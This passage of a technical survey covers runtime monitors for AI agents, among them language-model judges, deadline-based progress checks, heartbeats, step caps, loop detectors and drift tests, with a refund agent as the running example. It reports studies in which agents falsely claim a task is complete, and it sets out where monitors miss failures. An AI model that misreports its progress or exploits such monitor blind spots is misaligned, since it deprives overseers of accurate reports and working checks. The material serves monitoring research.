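|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 9 | 13 | 0.002 s |
| Jev 1.14 | 23 | 22 | 0.10 s |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 7 | 3.75 s |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 23 | 16 | 30.5 s |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 4 | not measured |

The driving model makes a new plan every tenth of a second. The fixed rules are easily fast enough to check every plan, but they miss nearly two thirds of the mismatches. DeepSeek could check only about one plan in 38. Jev, a model that returns a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text, is almost fast enough to check every plan, but it raises more false alarms than any other monitor in the table. A shop, however, can hold a payment for four seconds without much trouble, so a judge that is too slow to check every plan in a car may be fast enough for a refund agent.

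The fixed rules did badly partly because they are least suited to tasks like matching free text, so their score doesn't measure how well a rule would add up refunds. The information given to a judge mattered more than the size of its model. Without the lane data, a judge could mistake an ordinary bend in the road for a lane change, and even Claude Opus 5.5 raised 15 false alarms. The small Qwen3.5-4B scored better overall with the lane data than Claude Opus 5.5 did without it. By analogy, a judge for the refund agent should receive the running total and the approval record, so it doesn't have to work them out from a long conversation.

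An operator can adjust a judge to miss fewer violations or to raise fewer false alarms, but usually not both. The judges of Yu and colleagues scored each plan from 1 (contradiction) to 5 (clear match) and raised an alarm at 2 or below. When only a score of 1 raised an alarm, 77% to 88% of alarms from the judges with lane data were correct, but these judges caught at most 42% of the mismatches. When scores of 4 or below raised an alarm, they caught at least 88%, but most alarms were false. Requiring two alarms in a row involves a similar trade-off and delays each alarm by one plan. With Qwen3.5-4B, it raised the share of correct alarms from 58% to 88% but lowered the share of mismatches caught from 88% to 60%.

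Nine of the 100 plans were unsafe, and every judge with lane data flagged the same seven of them. The other two matched their explanations, so even a perfect monitor for mismatches would not have flagged them. All of these checks used recordings, so the experiment doesn't show whether acting on the alarms would have made the driving safer.

Companies can also combine checks. Meta uses LlamaFirewall, which includes a detector for malicious prompts, a language model that audits the agent's reasoning, and an analysis of generated code. According to Dantas and colleagues, it reduced the success rate of attacks in AgentDojo, a security benchmark for agents, by 90%, to 1.75%. Attackers who adapt to the defence may succeed more often in practice.

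### Translating policy into rules

Completeness covers only the rules the monitor receives, so it depends on how well someone translates the written policy into formal rules. If the translation omits a condition, the operator may take the absence of alerts as proof of compliance.

The survey's most discouraging figures on translation come from Planetarium, a benchmark that tests how well language models translate descriptions of planning problems into a formal planning language. GPT-4o produced valid syntax in 96.1% of cases but the correct meaning in only 24.8%, and the best fine-tuned model reached 34.2%. These figures are already old, so they are weak evidence about current models. They also concern planning problems, which are a different kind of text from a company's refund rules.

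Kamath and colleagues ran a more relevant test, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated the shop's policy into Agent-C's language. The generated rules differed from the handwritten ones, mainly by including unnecessary checks. On the ordinary shop tasks, the Qwen3-8B agent reached 100% conformance and 42.1% utility with either set of rules. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one policy and one agent model, with no adversarial customers. A missing rule against fraud could go unnoticed in such a test, because honest customers would rarely give the agent a reason to break it. The survey found no study with an error rate below 10% for translating the meaning of requirements in open-ended domains.

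Handwritten rules can omit conditions from a policy too. The shop's policy allows a refund only to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. Agent-C's published rule for returns checks that the payment method is the original one or has an identifier containing "gift_card". It does not check that the card exists or belongs to the customer. The payment software or another rule may check this, but if neither does, the agent could send a refund to a stranger's gift card and Agent-C would still report full conformance.

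## Why does a progress monitor need a time bound?

Per-action monitors check only what an agent does, so they can't detect that it has stopped working on a ticket. The shop's requirement that the agent eventually resolve every ticket or hand it to a person is meant to rule this out, but as written it can never trigger an alarm.

### No verdict without a deadline

If one run covers the whole ticket queue, the requirement becomes "every request eventually gets an answer", which no finite record can prove or disprove. Amjad and colleagues prove this by extending an arbitrary finite record in two ways. If endless answers follow, the run satisfies the requirement, and if endless requests follow without an answer, the run violates it. Recording more events wouldn't help, because any longer record has the same two continuations.

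A monitor could give provisional verdicts instead. Amjad and colleagues describe RV-LTL, a version of LTL that replaces "not yet known" with "presumably true" or "presumably false", judging the run as if it had just ended. These verdicts are not guaranteed to be sound. For the shop's queue, the verdict would be "presumably false" whenever a ticket was open. A shop with 5,000 tickets a day nearly always has one open, so the verdict would be much the same whether the agent was working well or had hung.

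### What a deadline changes

A time bound turns the requirement into a safety property, as the 48-hour limit did for a single ticket. If the rule is "every request gets an answer within *d* minutes" and *d* = 60, a run has permanently broken it when a request that arrived at 9:00 has no answer by 10:00. Liu and Stoller (2020), in *Assurance of Distributed Algorithms and Systems*, use this bounded form for all their liveness checks because every execution of a real system is finite.

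The time bound has to be in the right place. Amara, Foughali and colleagues (2026), in *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics*, give a general rule for metric temporal logic (MTL), which extends LTL with time intervals. To apply it, rewrite the requirement as "there is *not* eventually a request that is *not* eventually answered". Then count how many "not"s apply to each "eventually" that has no time limit:

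- If the number is always odd, some monitor is sound and complete for violations.
- If the number is always even, some monitor is sound and complete for satisfaction.

The "eventually" for the request has one "not" and the "eventually" for the answer has two, so the requirement fits neither case. With a 60-minute limit on the answer, the only "eventually" without a limit is the one for the request, which has an odd number of "nots", so a monitor can report every violation. With a limit on the request instead, the requirement covers only requests from, say, the first hour, and each of them may wait forever for an answer, so a monitor could confirm the requirement but never report a violation.

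A progress monitor also needs a clock. The per-action monitors described earlier update their verdicts when an event arrives, but a hung agent may produce no more events. *Time for Timed Monitorability* (Grosen, Kauffman and colleagues, 2025) therefore bases each verdict on both the record and the current time. In one of its examples, event *a* must happen within the first 10 time units and event *b* must not happen within the first 20. The record contains *a* at time 3 and an irrelevant event at time 7. The verdict is "not yet known" at time 7 and "true" at time 22, although no further event has arrived. Similarly, if the last event for a ticket was its opening at 9:00, the verdict is "not yet known" at 9:30 and becomes "false" once 10:00 has passed.

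For one ticket, a monitor can always reach a definite verdict on the bounded requirement, because it is met if the answer arrives in time and violated if the deadline passes first. For the endless queue, a monitor can report violations but can never confirm that all future tickets will be answered on time.

### Checking with timers

Liu and Stoller reduce liveness checking to safety checking plus timeouts. They work with distributed algorithms, in which programs on several machines cooperate by exchanging messages. Each program sends a copy of its messages to a separate checker, which handles a deadline in three steps:

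1. When the checker receives the first event, such as a request, it starts a timer.
2. When the timer runs out, the checker searches its records for the expected second event, such as the answer.
3. If the second event is missing, the checker reports a violation.

Each request has its own timer, so the checker can follow many at once. The checker can also set a time limit for the whole execution. For the refund agent, the first event would be a ticket being opened, and the second would be that ticket being resolved or handed over.

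The timers use the checker's own clock, so the machines don't need synchronised clocks. But the checker measures the time between the arrival of two reports, which may differ from the time between the events. If the report of a resolution arrives three minutes late, a ticket that the agent resolved in minute 58 still raises an alarm at minute 60. Liu and Stoller note that timestamps from the original programs can make the measurement more precise.

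A simpler monitor has no timers and lists the overdue tickets every few minutes. It doesn't have to run all the time. Grosen and colleagues show how to calculate the shortest time before a definite verdict becomes possible, for requirements written as a deterministic timed automaton (an automaton with clocks and never more than one possible move). For the queue, an alarm can't come before the oldest open ticket reaches its deadline. If no ticket is open, it can't come for another *d* minutes.

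### How late the alarm comes

Suppose the agent must answer each request within *d* minutes, and the monitor checks the queue every *p* minutes. If the agent never answers a request, the monitor raises an alarm at its first check after the deadline, between *d* and *d* + *p* minutes after the request.

The agent may have been stuck for most of that time. If it stalls *s* minutes after the request, the alarm comes between *d* − *s* and *d* + *p* − *s* minutes after the stall. With *d* = 60 and *p* = 5, the alarm for a ticket that stalls in minute 2 comes 58 to 63 minutes after the stall. Checking every minute would shorten the delay by at most four minutes, because nearly all of it comes from the deadline.

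A shorter deadline raises the alarm earlier but also flags more healthy tickets that are just slow. Suppose the shop handles 5,000 tickets a day, 99% of healthy tickets finish within 20 minutes, and 99.9% finish within 60. The last column of the table assumes the agent also gets stuck on ten tickets a day.

| Deadline | Healthy tickets that miss it each day | Delay after a stall in minute 2 | Alarms that mark a stuck ticket |
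|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | about 5 | 58 to 63 minutes | 10 of 15 |
| 20 minutes | about 50 | 18 to 23 minutes | 10 of 60 |

With the 20-minute deadline, ten customers get help 40 minutes sooner, but staff have to look at 45 more healthy tickets. This may be worthwhile if staff can see at a glance that the agent is still working, but not if they start to ignore the alarms.

A monitor that lists only open tickets will raise slightly fewer false alarms than the table shows, because some late tickets close before the next check. If a ticket closes in minute 61 and the check comes in minute 63, the monitor never reports the missed deadline. So it is incomplete for the bounded requirement, though it still finds every ticket that stays stuck. To report every missed deadline, it must also compare the opening and closing times of finished tickets.

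The false-alarm rate also depends on conditions outside the agent. If the order database slows down and the share of healthy tickets that take over an hour rises from 0.1% to 1%, the 60-minute deadline produces 50 false alarms a day instead of five.

### Measuring progress before the deadline

A monitor can react sooner if it measures how far the work has advanced. *Avis* (Taylor, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tests drone software by making sensors fail during simulated flights. It first records healthy flights and finds the largest difference between any two of them at the same moment. It reports a lack of progress when a test flight differs from every healthy flight by more than that amount. Detection takes tens of seconds when Avis compares only the drone's position, but seconds when it also compares acceleration and operating mode (such as take-off or landing).

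The shop could similarly set a deadline for each stage of a ticket. If the agent has to find the order within five minutes and the monitor checks every five minutes, a ticket that stalls in minute 2, before the lookup, triggers an alarm three to eight minutes later. But each extra deadline adds its own false alarms. An unusual ticket may also look stuck because it doesn't follow the usual route. Avis has the same weakness, because it treats difference from healthy flights as a lack of progress.

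An agent is sometimes right to stop working on its task. A drone with a failed sensor may abandon its mission and fly home, so Avis lets developers name safe modes in which the usual progress check doesn't apply. Avis then needs another check, for example that the drone is getting closer to its launch site. A refund agent may have to wait for a customer's reply, and the shop could pause the 60-minute clock during the wait. But if the agent wrongly marked a ticket as "waiting for customer", the ticket would never reach its deadline, so the waiting state needs a time limit too.

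### Late successes

Suppose the monitor raises an alarm when a ticket is still unresolved after 60 minutes, and the agent resolves it after 70. The alarm is correct under the rule "resolved within 60 minutes" but false under the original requirement, "eventually resolved". A monitor that is sound for the bounded rule can therefore be unsound for the original requirement.

A longer deadline would make such cases rarer, but no finite deadline can rule them out. Completeness is easier to keep, because a ticket the agent never resolves will miss any deadline. A monitor that catches every missed deadline therefore also catches every ticket that would have stayed open forever.

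A progress monitor can raise an alarm about something that is only late, as happened in Liu and Stoller's experiment. In their example program, one process sends a question to ten others, waits for all the replies and then sends everyone the outcome. They first allowed 0.0001 seconds for the outcome to reach all ten. The checker raised an alarm because one process hadn't received it yet, but it arrived moments later. At the end of the same run, a safety check confirmed that all ten had the same outcome. When Liu and Stoller increased the limit to 0.01 seconds, the alarm didn't occur in dozens of runs.

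They then made the software drop 10% of messages, and some runs exceeded their overall time limit. The resulting alarms probably marked real failures, because the program waits for every reply and never resends a lost question. But a timeout alone doesn't show whether a message was lost or is only slow.

### Failure detectors

The same problem arises in any network where one computer has to decide whether another has crashed. Chandra and Toueg (1996), in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, studied programs that list the computers they suspect of having crashed. A failure detector of this kind may be wrong, and may later withdraw a suspicion. Chandra and Toueg described such detectors by two properties:

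- Completeness means that the detector eventually suspects every crashed computer and never withdraws the suspicion.
- Accuracy limits how often it suspects computers that are still working. In the strictest form, it never does. In a weaker form, it may do so for a while but eventually stops.

A detector based on timeouts can achieve the weaker form of accuracy if message delays have an upper limit, even if the limit is unknown. Whenever a suspicion turns out to be wrong, the detector lengthens its timeout. After enough mistakes, the timeout exceeds the limit and the mistakes stop.

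This method suits the refund agent less well. Healthy tickets may have no maximum duration, and if one legitimate case takes two days, the monitor would then wait two days before reporting any stuck ticket. The shop would do better to accept a known rate of false alarms. Unlike a crashed computer, a stuck agent may keep calling tools and sending messages, so activity doesn't prove that a ticket is advancing.

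Completeness in this sense is itself a liveness property. A detector that takes a year to notice a crash still satisfies it. Chen, Toueg and Aguilera (2002), in *On the Quality of Service of Failure Detectors*, therefore proposed measures that a user can put numbers on:

- Detection time runs from the crash to the moment when the detector begins to suspect the computer permanently.
- Mistake recurrence time is the time between one false suspicion and the next.
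- Mistake duration is the time the detector takes to correct a false suspicion.

For the shop's queue, five false alarms a day means an average of 4.8 hours between them, and 50 a day means about 29 minutes. If an alarm comes in minute 63 and the agent resolves the ticket in minute 70, the false alarm lasts seven minutes. The shop can choose the longest detection time it will tolerate, then calculate how many false alarms its staff would have to handle.

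### Why blocking can't enforce a deadline

A monitor can't enforce a deadline because it can't stop time from passing. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin and others, 2013) explains this by separating controllable events, which a monitor can prevent, from events it can only observe. A refund request is controllable if it has to pass through the monitor, but the passing of time is only observable. Blocking the agent's other actions would make a late answer more likely.

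Blocking can enforce a minimum wait. Grosen and colleagues mention the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose control program had to wait eight seconds before switching between X-ray and electron modes. A monitor can enforce this rule by blocking an early switch. It can't enforce a rule that the machine must switch within eight seconds, unless it can change the mode itself.

The monitor can enforce the shop's requirement itself, because handing a ticket to a person counts as meeting it. In minute 59, the monitor can stop the agent and hand over the ticket. It has to stop the agent first, since otherwise the agent and the employee might both issue a refund. With the figures above, about five healthy tickets a day would go to the staff unnecessarily, or about 50 with a 20-minute deadline. The customer still has no guarantee of an answer, because the employee may leave the ticket unread,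 so the employee's part of the work needs its own deadline.

### Shields that steer the agent

Software that changes an agent's choices can enforce a liveness property without a deadline if it has a suitable model of the agent's surroundings. Anand, Nayak and colleagues developed such software, called a shield, in *Follow the STARs* (2025). Their shield works on learned policies, here meaning programs that assign a probability to each possible action and then pick one at random according to those probabilities.

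The shield needs a map of the possible states and the states that each action can lead to. It doesn't need to know how likely each result is. From the map, it works out three kinds of restriction:

- actions that the agent must never take;
- actions that the agent may take for a while but must eventually stop taking;
- groups of progress actions, from which the agent must keep choosing if it keeps returning to the states where they are available.

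For each group of progress actions, the shield counts how many times the agent has been in one of those states without choosing any action from the group. It multiplies the count by the enforcement parameter *γ* and adds the result to the probability of each progress action. It then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1, removes any action whose probability is at or below a small threshold, and rescales again. When the agent takes a progress action, the count returns to zero.

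Suppose an agent has two actions and chooses the progress action 10% of the time, with *γ* = 0.1 and a threshold of 5%. After eight missed opportunities, the progress action's score is 0.1 + 8 × 0.1 = 0.9, the same as the other action's, so each has a probability of 50%. If the agent misses 170 opportunities, the other action's probability falls to 5% and the shield removes it, so the agent has to take the progress action.

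Anand and colleagues prove that the shielded policy meets the goal from every state where the map shows it can be met. Depending on how the shield treats chance events, the guarantee covers every run or holds with probability 1. This is compatible with the fact that no monitor can give a verdict on an unbounded requirement from a finite record, because the shield never issues a verdict that the agent has succeeded or failed for good. The guarantee comes from the map, so a mistake in the map can invalidate the guarantee.

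They tested the shield on 383 simulated grids, in which a robot had learned to collect rewards but also had to keep returning to a target area. They compared it with making the robot's movements more random, which also brings the robot back to the target eventually. At similar levels of reward, the shielded robot visited the target much more often. A larger *γ* produced more visits but less reward, especially when the target was far from the rewards. In another test, a simulated lunar lander had learned to touch down safely, though not always on the landing pad, and the shield steered it towards the pad.

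A refund agent has no comparable map. Its customers can write anything, and finishing a ticket may depend on a reply that never comes. The shop could map only the ticket's status and treat handover, which is available in every state, as the progress action. The shield would then make a handover more likely each time the agent sent another message without resolving the ticket. It would still need access to the agent's action probabilities or a way to override the agent's choice.

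The Max Planck Institute for Software Systems (MPI-SWS), where Anand and colleagues work, has since extended this research to language-model agents that use tools. According to its project page, *Liveness Shielding of AI Systems*, this work translates written manuals into compliance checks and formal models for testing and debugging. The page describes liveness shields only for learned or probabilistic policies.

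## How are stuck agents detected, and after how long?

A 60-minute deadline catches every ticket that stays open, but the alarm may come almost an hour after the agent stalled. Other signals from agent software can raise an alarm sooner, but each one looks normal during some failures.

An agent can fail to finish a ticket in four ways. Its process (the running program) can die. The process can stay alive but be blocked, for example waiting for a database that never responds. The agent can get stuck in a loop, for example looking up the same order again and again. Or it can stop and wrongly report that the ticket is done.

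| Failure | Signals that reveal it | Signals that stay normal |
|---|---|---|
| Dead process | heartbeats stop, process exits | the ticket's last recorded status, such as "working" |
| Alive but blocked | progress counter and log stop growing | process still running, often heartbeats too |
| Busy in a loop | repeated actions, unchanged ticket, step or cost cap reached | heartbeats, progress counter, log growth |
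| False report of completion | the payment or order records don't match the report | all of the signals above, and the ticket meets its deadline |

### Heartbeats

A heartbeat is a short message that a program sends at regular intervals to show that it is running. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common format for heartbeats and other status messages, which agents send to a central server. The protocol is a working draft, and the paper reports no experiments.

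Each agent declares a heartbeat interval of between 1 and 300 seconds. If the server receives nothing from the agent for 2.5 intervals, it marks the agent as "unreachable". The extra time allows for one lost heartbeat and some network delay. In the draft's example, the interval is 10 seconds and the agent's last message arrives at 17:01:39, so the server marks it as unreachable at 17:02:04. The agent may have failed at any point in the 10 seconds after that message, so the alarm comes 15 to 25 seconds after the failure. With the longest permitted interval, the delay would be 7.5 to 12.5 minutes.

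A missing heartbeat can also mean that the network has failed, so the server may send a request to a web address the agent has registered for this purpose. If the agent answers, the fault is probably in the reporting rather than the agent.

Missing a stuck agent is the more serious mistake. It can happen when a program sends heartbeats from a separate thread, which runs alongside the main work and continues even if that work is blocked. Gosmar and colleagues recommend sending heartbeats from the main loop instead, so that they stop when the loop blocks. However, they may also stop during a long, healthy model call if the loop can't send messages while it waits.

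### Progress counters and log growth

The protocol has an optional progress counter for detecting blocked agents. The agent increases the counter after every completed step, such as a model call, a tool call or a message, and includes it in each heartbeat. The agent also declares how long the counter may stay the same. If that time runs out while the agent has a task in progress, the server marks the agent as "stalled".

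Tasks that are waiting for a customer, an approval or another agent don't count as in progress. If the agent declares a maximum duration when it starts a task, the server can mark the task as timed out after that time, even if the task is still waiting.

A monitor can also check whether the agent's log is growing, which doesn't require the agent to send a counter. Bernstein's *ProgressWatch* does this for coding agents that run from the command line. By default, it checks the log every 30 seconds, reports a stall after 120 seconds without growth, and signals the main program to kill the agent after 300 seconds. The first report therefore comes 120 to 150 seconds after the last log entry. Bernstein could kill a healthy agent during a long tool call that writes nothing to the log. According to its documentation, Bernstein can read the logs of Claude's command-line agent and plans to support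 five others. For agents without a readable log, it detects only that the process has exited, so it misses agents that are still running but blocked.

Suppose the shop treats 10 minutes without a new event as a stall and checks every 5 minutes. If a ticket's last event is at 9:02, it has been inactive for only 8 minutes at the 9:10 check, so the monitor raises the alarm at 9:15, after 13 minutes. In general, the monitor reports a silent stall 10 to 15 minutes after it begins.

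Suppose the agent looks up the same order every 20 seconds. Each lookup restarts the 10-minute clock, so the monitor never reports the loop, even after 180 lookups in an hour. The protocol's progress counter has the same weakness because it increases with every completed tool call, including repeated lookups.

### Caps on steps, tokens and cost

Most agent software alternates between asking the model for an action and carrying it out. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) surveyed 17 widely used frameworks and found that 13 normally end this cycle when the model signals that it has finished. The signal may be a set phrase, a call to a special "finish" tool, or a reply with no tool calls. If the model never gives the signal, the agent continues until something else stops it, usually a cap.

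Default iteration caps vary, even within one framework. In Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, the standard stopping rule caps iterations at 5, but the general template behind it caps them at 99. Teams should therefore set their own cap.

Suppose the refund agent has a cap of 50 steps, takes one step every 20 seconds, and enters a loop after step 8. The cap stops it 42 steps, or 14 minutes, later. This limits the damage but doesn't detect the loop. The documentation for AutoControl's *Stuck-Loop Guard (Agent Loop Progress Detection)* points out that a step or time budget can't distinguish a productive loop from a stuck one. The cap would also cut off a difficult ticket that needs 51 steps.

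A cap on tokens or cost limits spending more directly than a cap on steps, because later steps usually cost more. If the first model call reads 2,000 tokens and each later call reads 1,000 more than the one before, 10 calls read 65,000 tokens and 50 calls read about 1.3 million, roughly 20 times as many.

The cap also has to cover the whole loop. Suppose each attempt at a ticket has a cap of 50 steps, but another program starts a new attempt whenever one fails. With no limit on the number of attempts, the agent can run forever without any attempt exceeding its cap.

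### Finding missing caps before deployment

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, call such failures infinite agentic loops. These are cycles of model calls, tool calls or handoffs between agents with no effective limit. Their program, IAL-Scan, looks for them by static analysis, which means that it examines an agent's code without running it:

1. It translates code from eight agent frameworks into a common description of loops, model calls, tool calls, changes to stored data, and limits.
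2. It connects these elements in a graph, including connections that exist only through the framework. For example, a framework may send a tool's result back to the model although the developer never wrote a loop.
3. It finds cycles that the agent can reach and that repeat costly operations or keep adding to stored data.
4. It checks whether a limit covers each cycle. An exit that depends on the model's output doesn't count, because the model may never produce that output.
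5. A language model removes likely false alarms.

Hou and colleagues ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 public code repositories. Its static analysis found 340 candidates, and its language model reduced them to 74. Two of the researchers reviewed these by hand and confirmed 68, in 47 projects, a precision of 91.9%. The most common causes were unlimited retries (17 cases), unlimited repeated tool calls (16) and conversations between agents with no limit on turns (14).

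One confirmed case was in a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA. If the model returned an empty answer, the software added a message asking for a real one and tried again, with no limit on retries. Each retry made the conversation longer. The reviewers confirmed cases like this by reading code, not by observing an endless run, so the cases show only that a loop could run without limit.

All six false alarms were loops with effective limits that were hard to find in the code, such as a counter outside the loop. Hou and colleagues also found seven loops that IAL-Scan had missed, by reviewing alerts from a coding agent and from a language model that read the files one by one. IAL-Scan may have missed more, since nobody reviewed every repository by hand. Its results also vary slightly between runs. The static analysis always found the same 340 candidates, but after IAL-Scan's language model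 had filtered them, three runs retained 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed loops.

A check like this is useful before the shop releases an agent, because adding a missing cap takes little work. The check doesn't show whether the agent will make progress within the cap. Hou and colleagues exclude failures that depend on the meaning of the agent's actions and can't be inferred from code. A refund agent with a 50-step cap would pass even if it wasted 42 steps on every difficult ticket.

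### Repetition rules

To stop a loop before it reaches a cap, a monitor can look for repeated actions. The documentation for OpenHands' *agent stuck detector*, part of a platform for coding agents, includes these rules:

- The same action produces the same result at least four times.
- The same action leads to an error at least three times.
- The agent sends at least three messages in a row without user input or meaningful progress.
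- The agent alternates between two actions, with the same two results, for at least six cycles.

If the refund agent looks up the same order every 20 seconds, it meets the first condition one minute after the first lookup. The inactivity monitor would never report this loop, and the 50-step cap would take 14 minutes to stop it.

Such rules can miss loops in which the actions vary slightly. They would not count searches for "Anna Smith", then "A. Smith", then "Smith, Anna" as repeats. OpenHands also examines only the history since the last user message. If the shop copied this rule and counted customers as users, an agent could keep asking for an order number it had already received without being detected, because each reply would restart the count.

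A monitor can also check whether the agent's actions have any effect. zeptoclaw, a small personal assistant that can operate a screen, stores a short code (a hash) computed from each screen and treats three unchanged screens in a row as a sign that it may be stuck. AutoControl has a similar rule. The shop could likewise raise an alarm if 15 actions leave the ticket's status, refunds and approvals all unchanged. This would catch the varied name searches, but it would also flag some long, legitimate conversations.

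Exact repetition can be legitimate too. An agent that checks once a minute for a supervisor's approval may get the answer "pending" four times in a row. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, has a feature called *doom loop detection* that lets them make exceptions for tools that repeat harmlessly. Developers can also choose what happens as the repetitions increase: record the loop, give the model a hint, use a stronger model for the next turn, block the call, or stop the agent. According to the documentation, blocking the call without stopping the agent can leave the model retrying it forever, unless a separate stopping rule applies.

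### Monitoring the agent's reasoning

A language model used as a monitor may detect a loop in which an agent repeats the same reasoning in different words. *The Cognitive Companion* (Khan and Khan, 2026) tested two such monitors on Gemma 4 E4B, a small open-weight model.

The first monitor uses the same model as the agent. Every two steps, it reads the last three steps and classifies the agent as on track, looping, drifting from the task, or stuck. If it finds a problem, it adds advice to the agent's next prompt. This monitor took up about 11% of the total running time.

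The second monitor is a probe, a simple statistical classifier that uses the model's internal values while the model generates text. It needs no extra model calls, and Khan and Khan measured no added running time. The operator needs access to those internal values, so the probe wouldn't work with most commercial models.

In the best training run, the probe had an AUROC of 0.840. This is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen degraded step a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, and guessing would give 0.5. The figure comes from only 35 examples, 10 of them degraded. The first monitor also supplied the labels, so the probe learned to reproduce that monitor's labels, which may have been wrong. In a later run, only three examples were degraded, too few to calculate an AUROC.

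The effect on the agent is even less certain. In the first test, where the agent discussed the liar paradox ("this sentence is false"), the language-model monitor reduced the overlap in wording between consecutive steps by 52%. Over six tasks, however, its average effects on quality and repetition were close to zero. The probe's average effect on quality was larger but varied widely between tasks. Each condition had three runs per task, and the agent's own model judged the quality.

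Khan and Khan conclude that the monitors help most on loop-prone or open-ended tasks. Their figures don't support this well for the language-model monitor. On the two loop-prone tasks, its effects on quality were +0.71 and −0.82 standard deviations, which average about −0.06, but their summary gives the average as +0.37. The tasks were also six-step reasoning exercises with no tools or customers, so the study is weak evidence that either monitor would help a refund agent. Detecting failing runs from larger sets of past runs is a separate line of research.

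### When the agent reports its own progress

The simplest monitor would ask the agent how far it has got. Wang and colleagues tested whether agents answer reliably, using τ²-bench, a successor to the τ-bench customer-service benchmark. They told each agent to end every message to the customer with one of four labels: it still needs information, it is ready to act, it has acted but not finished, or it has completed the task. They determined the correct label by replaying the conversation up to that point in a fresh copy of the benchmark and checking the resulting data. The data are the same whether an agent still needs information or is ready to act, so they accepted either label before the agent acted.

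Of the 11 models that ran the full set of telecom tasks, seven included a label in at least 93% of the messages that needed one, and four did so in about 10% or fewer. Among the models that usually gave a label, accuracy depended heavily on the stage of the task:

| Model | Before acting | Partway through | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 | 90.6–99.4% | 5.8–11.5% | 87.3–88.9% |
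| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100.0% | 48.1% |

The last two models often wrapped their replies in extra formatting, which Wang and colleagues removed before calculating these figures. Otherwise, none of GPT-6 Astra's labels would have counted. A shop's software that expected an exact format could fail in the same way.

Most wrong labels were out of date. Among the five models that did worst partway through a task, 82% to 90% of the wrong labels at that point described a stage the agent had already passed, and the other 10% to 18% marked an unfinished task as complete. About nine in ten of the labels from GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 partway through were wrong, so roughly 9% to 17% of their messages at that point falsely reported completion. GPT-6 Astra made the opposite mistake and often labelled finished tasks as unfinished. A monitor that relied on its labels would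 keep raising alarms about resolved tickets.

Wang and colleagues also built StageIF, a more controlled test with 12 scripted scenarios in which the correct label was fixed before the model answered. Most models again did worse partway through a task than at the end, but often because they left out the label or called a tool instead of reporting. Reminders and other simple changes to the instructions didn't generally solve the problem.

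In another test, the researchers removed a tool the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. False reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine models, although the task was no closer to being finished. Some of these reports may have referred only to the model's own part of the task. They would still matter if, for example, a shop's agent closed a refund ticket because the payments team was supposed to send the money, and nobody sent it.

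Using these labels to stop an agent can cause failures. In a test with eight models, agents that stopped according to the label completed 13 percentage points fewer tasks than agents that stopped when they made no tool call. Missing labels ended 22.7% of the runs that used labels, and false claims of completion ended 1.6%. The two groups had different instructions, so the stopping rule may not explain the whole difference.

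### Checking the result

When an agent falsely reports that it has finished, the other signals stay normal. In one τ²-bench run, an agent had to restore a customer's internet speed to at least 200 megabits per second. It measured 27.5, called the "done" tool and stopped. It hadn't crashed, stalled, looped or reached a cap, and only comparing the measured speed with the goal could reveal the failure.

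The shop can make similar comparisons. If the agent closes a ticket as "refunded", the monitor looks for a matching payment in the payment software's records. If the agent reports a handover, the monitor checks that the ticket is in a staff member's queue. The monitor runs each check when the agent closes the ticket, so it can report a mismatch within seconds. Wang and colleagues recommend checking progress reports against independent data wherever they exist. However, developers have to write these checks for each kind of task.

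Such a check can also be a safety rule that forbids the agent from closing a ticket as "refunded" before a refund is on record. A per-action monitor can then block the false report before it takes effect. The agent might not recover from the block, so the ticket still needs a deadline.

Some tickets have no record to compare with. If a customer asks how to wash a jumper, the database can show that the agent replied but not whether the answer was useful. The shop could have a model judge read the conversation, though such judges make errors, or wait for the customer to complain, which may take days.

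## How many runs must a drift monitor see before it can raise an alarm?

The monitors described so far check one ticket at a time. None of them would raise an alarm if the shop's refund rate rose from 5% to 7%, because every extra refund could be within the limit, on time and correctly recorded. A drift monitor can detect the rise, but it needs hundreds or thousands of tickets, and its alarm means only that a change is likely.

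### Why a rate needs many runs

Requirements on many runs, such as a limit on the refund rate, are hyperproperties. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines a hyperproperty as a set of permitted systems, where each system is a set of runs.

Mean response time is one example. Suppose a system runs 100 times and responds once per run, taking 0.5 seconds in 99 runs and 20 seconds in the other. If every run must have a mean below 1 second, a monitor can detect the violation from the slow run alone. If the mean over all runs must be below 1 second, the system complies, with a mean of about 0.7 seconds. Whether the slow run is acceptable then depends on the other 99, so a monitor that receives only one run can't check this rule.

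If engineers have a probabilistic model of a system, they can calculate such figures without watching any runs. *HyperPCTL* (Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour, 2018) presents a logic for probabilistic hyperproperties and an algorithm that checks them on Markov chains, which are models with a fixed probability for each step. The shop has no such model of its agent and customers, so it has to estimate the rate from a sample.

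Joining all the tickets into one endless run doesn't avoid the problem. *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç, 2023) shows that no finite record can rule out any value for the average response time of an endless run. Similarly, after 10,000 tickets with a 7% refund rate, a long enough stretch at a lower rate could bring the long-run average back to 5%. A drift monitor therefore assumes something about how tickets vary by chance, and raises an alarm when the record would be very unlikely without a change.

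### Comparing two batches

The simplest drift monitor compares a batch of recent tickets with a batch from before. Suppose the true rates are 5% and 7%, and each batch has *n* tickets. The standard error of the difference between the two observed rates, which measures how much that difference varies by chance, is

√((0.05 × 0.95 + 0.07 × 0.93) / *n*).

At a 5% significance level, the test raises an alarm when the observed difference is more than 1.96 standard errors in either direction. If nothing has changed, this happens in 5% of tests. The shop also wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of an alarm when the rate has risen to 7%. That requires the true difference of 0.02 to equal about 2.8 standard errors, which gives *n* ≈ 2,200 tickets in each batch.

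If years of old tickets have established a baseline of 5%, the shop needs only one new batch of about 1,000. In both cases, it has to choose the batch size in advance and test once. The test still misses a rise to 7% one time in five. It misses more often if the rise comes halfway through the batch, because the earlier tickets lower the batch's average.

### Testing every day

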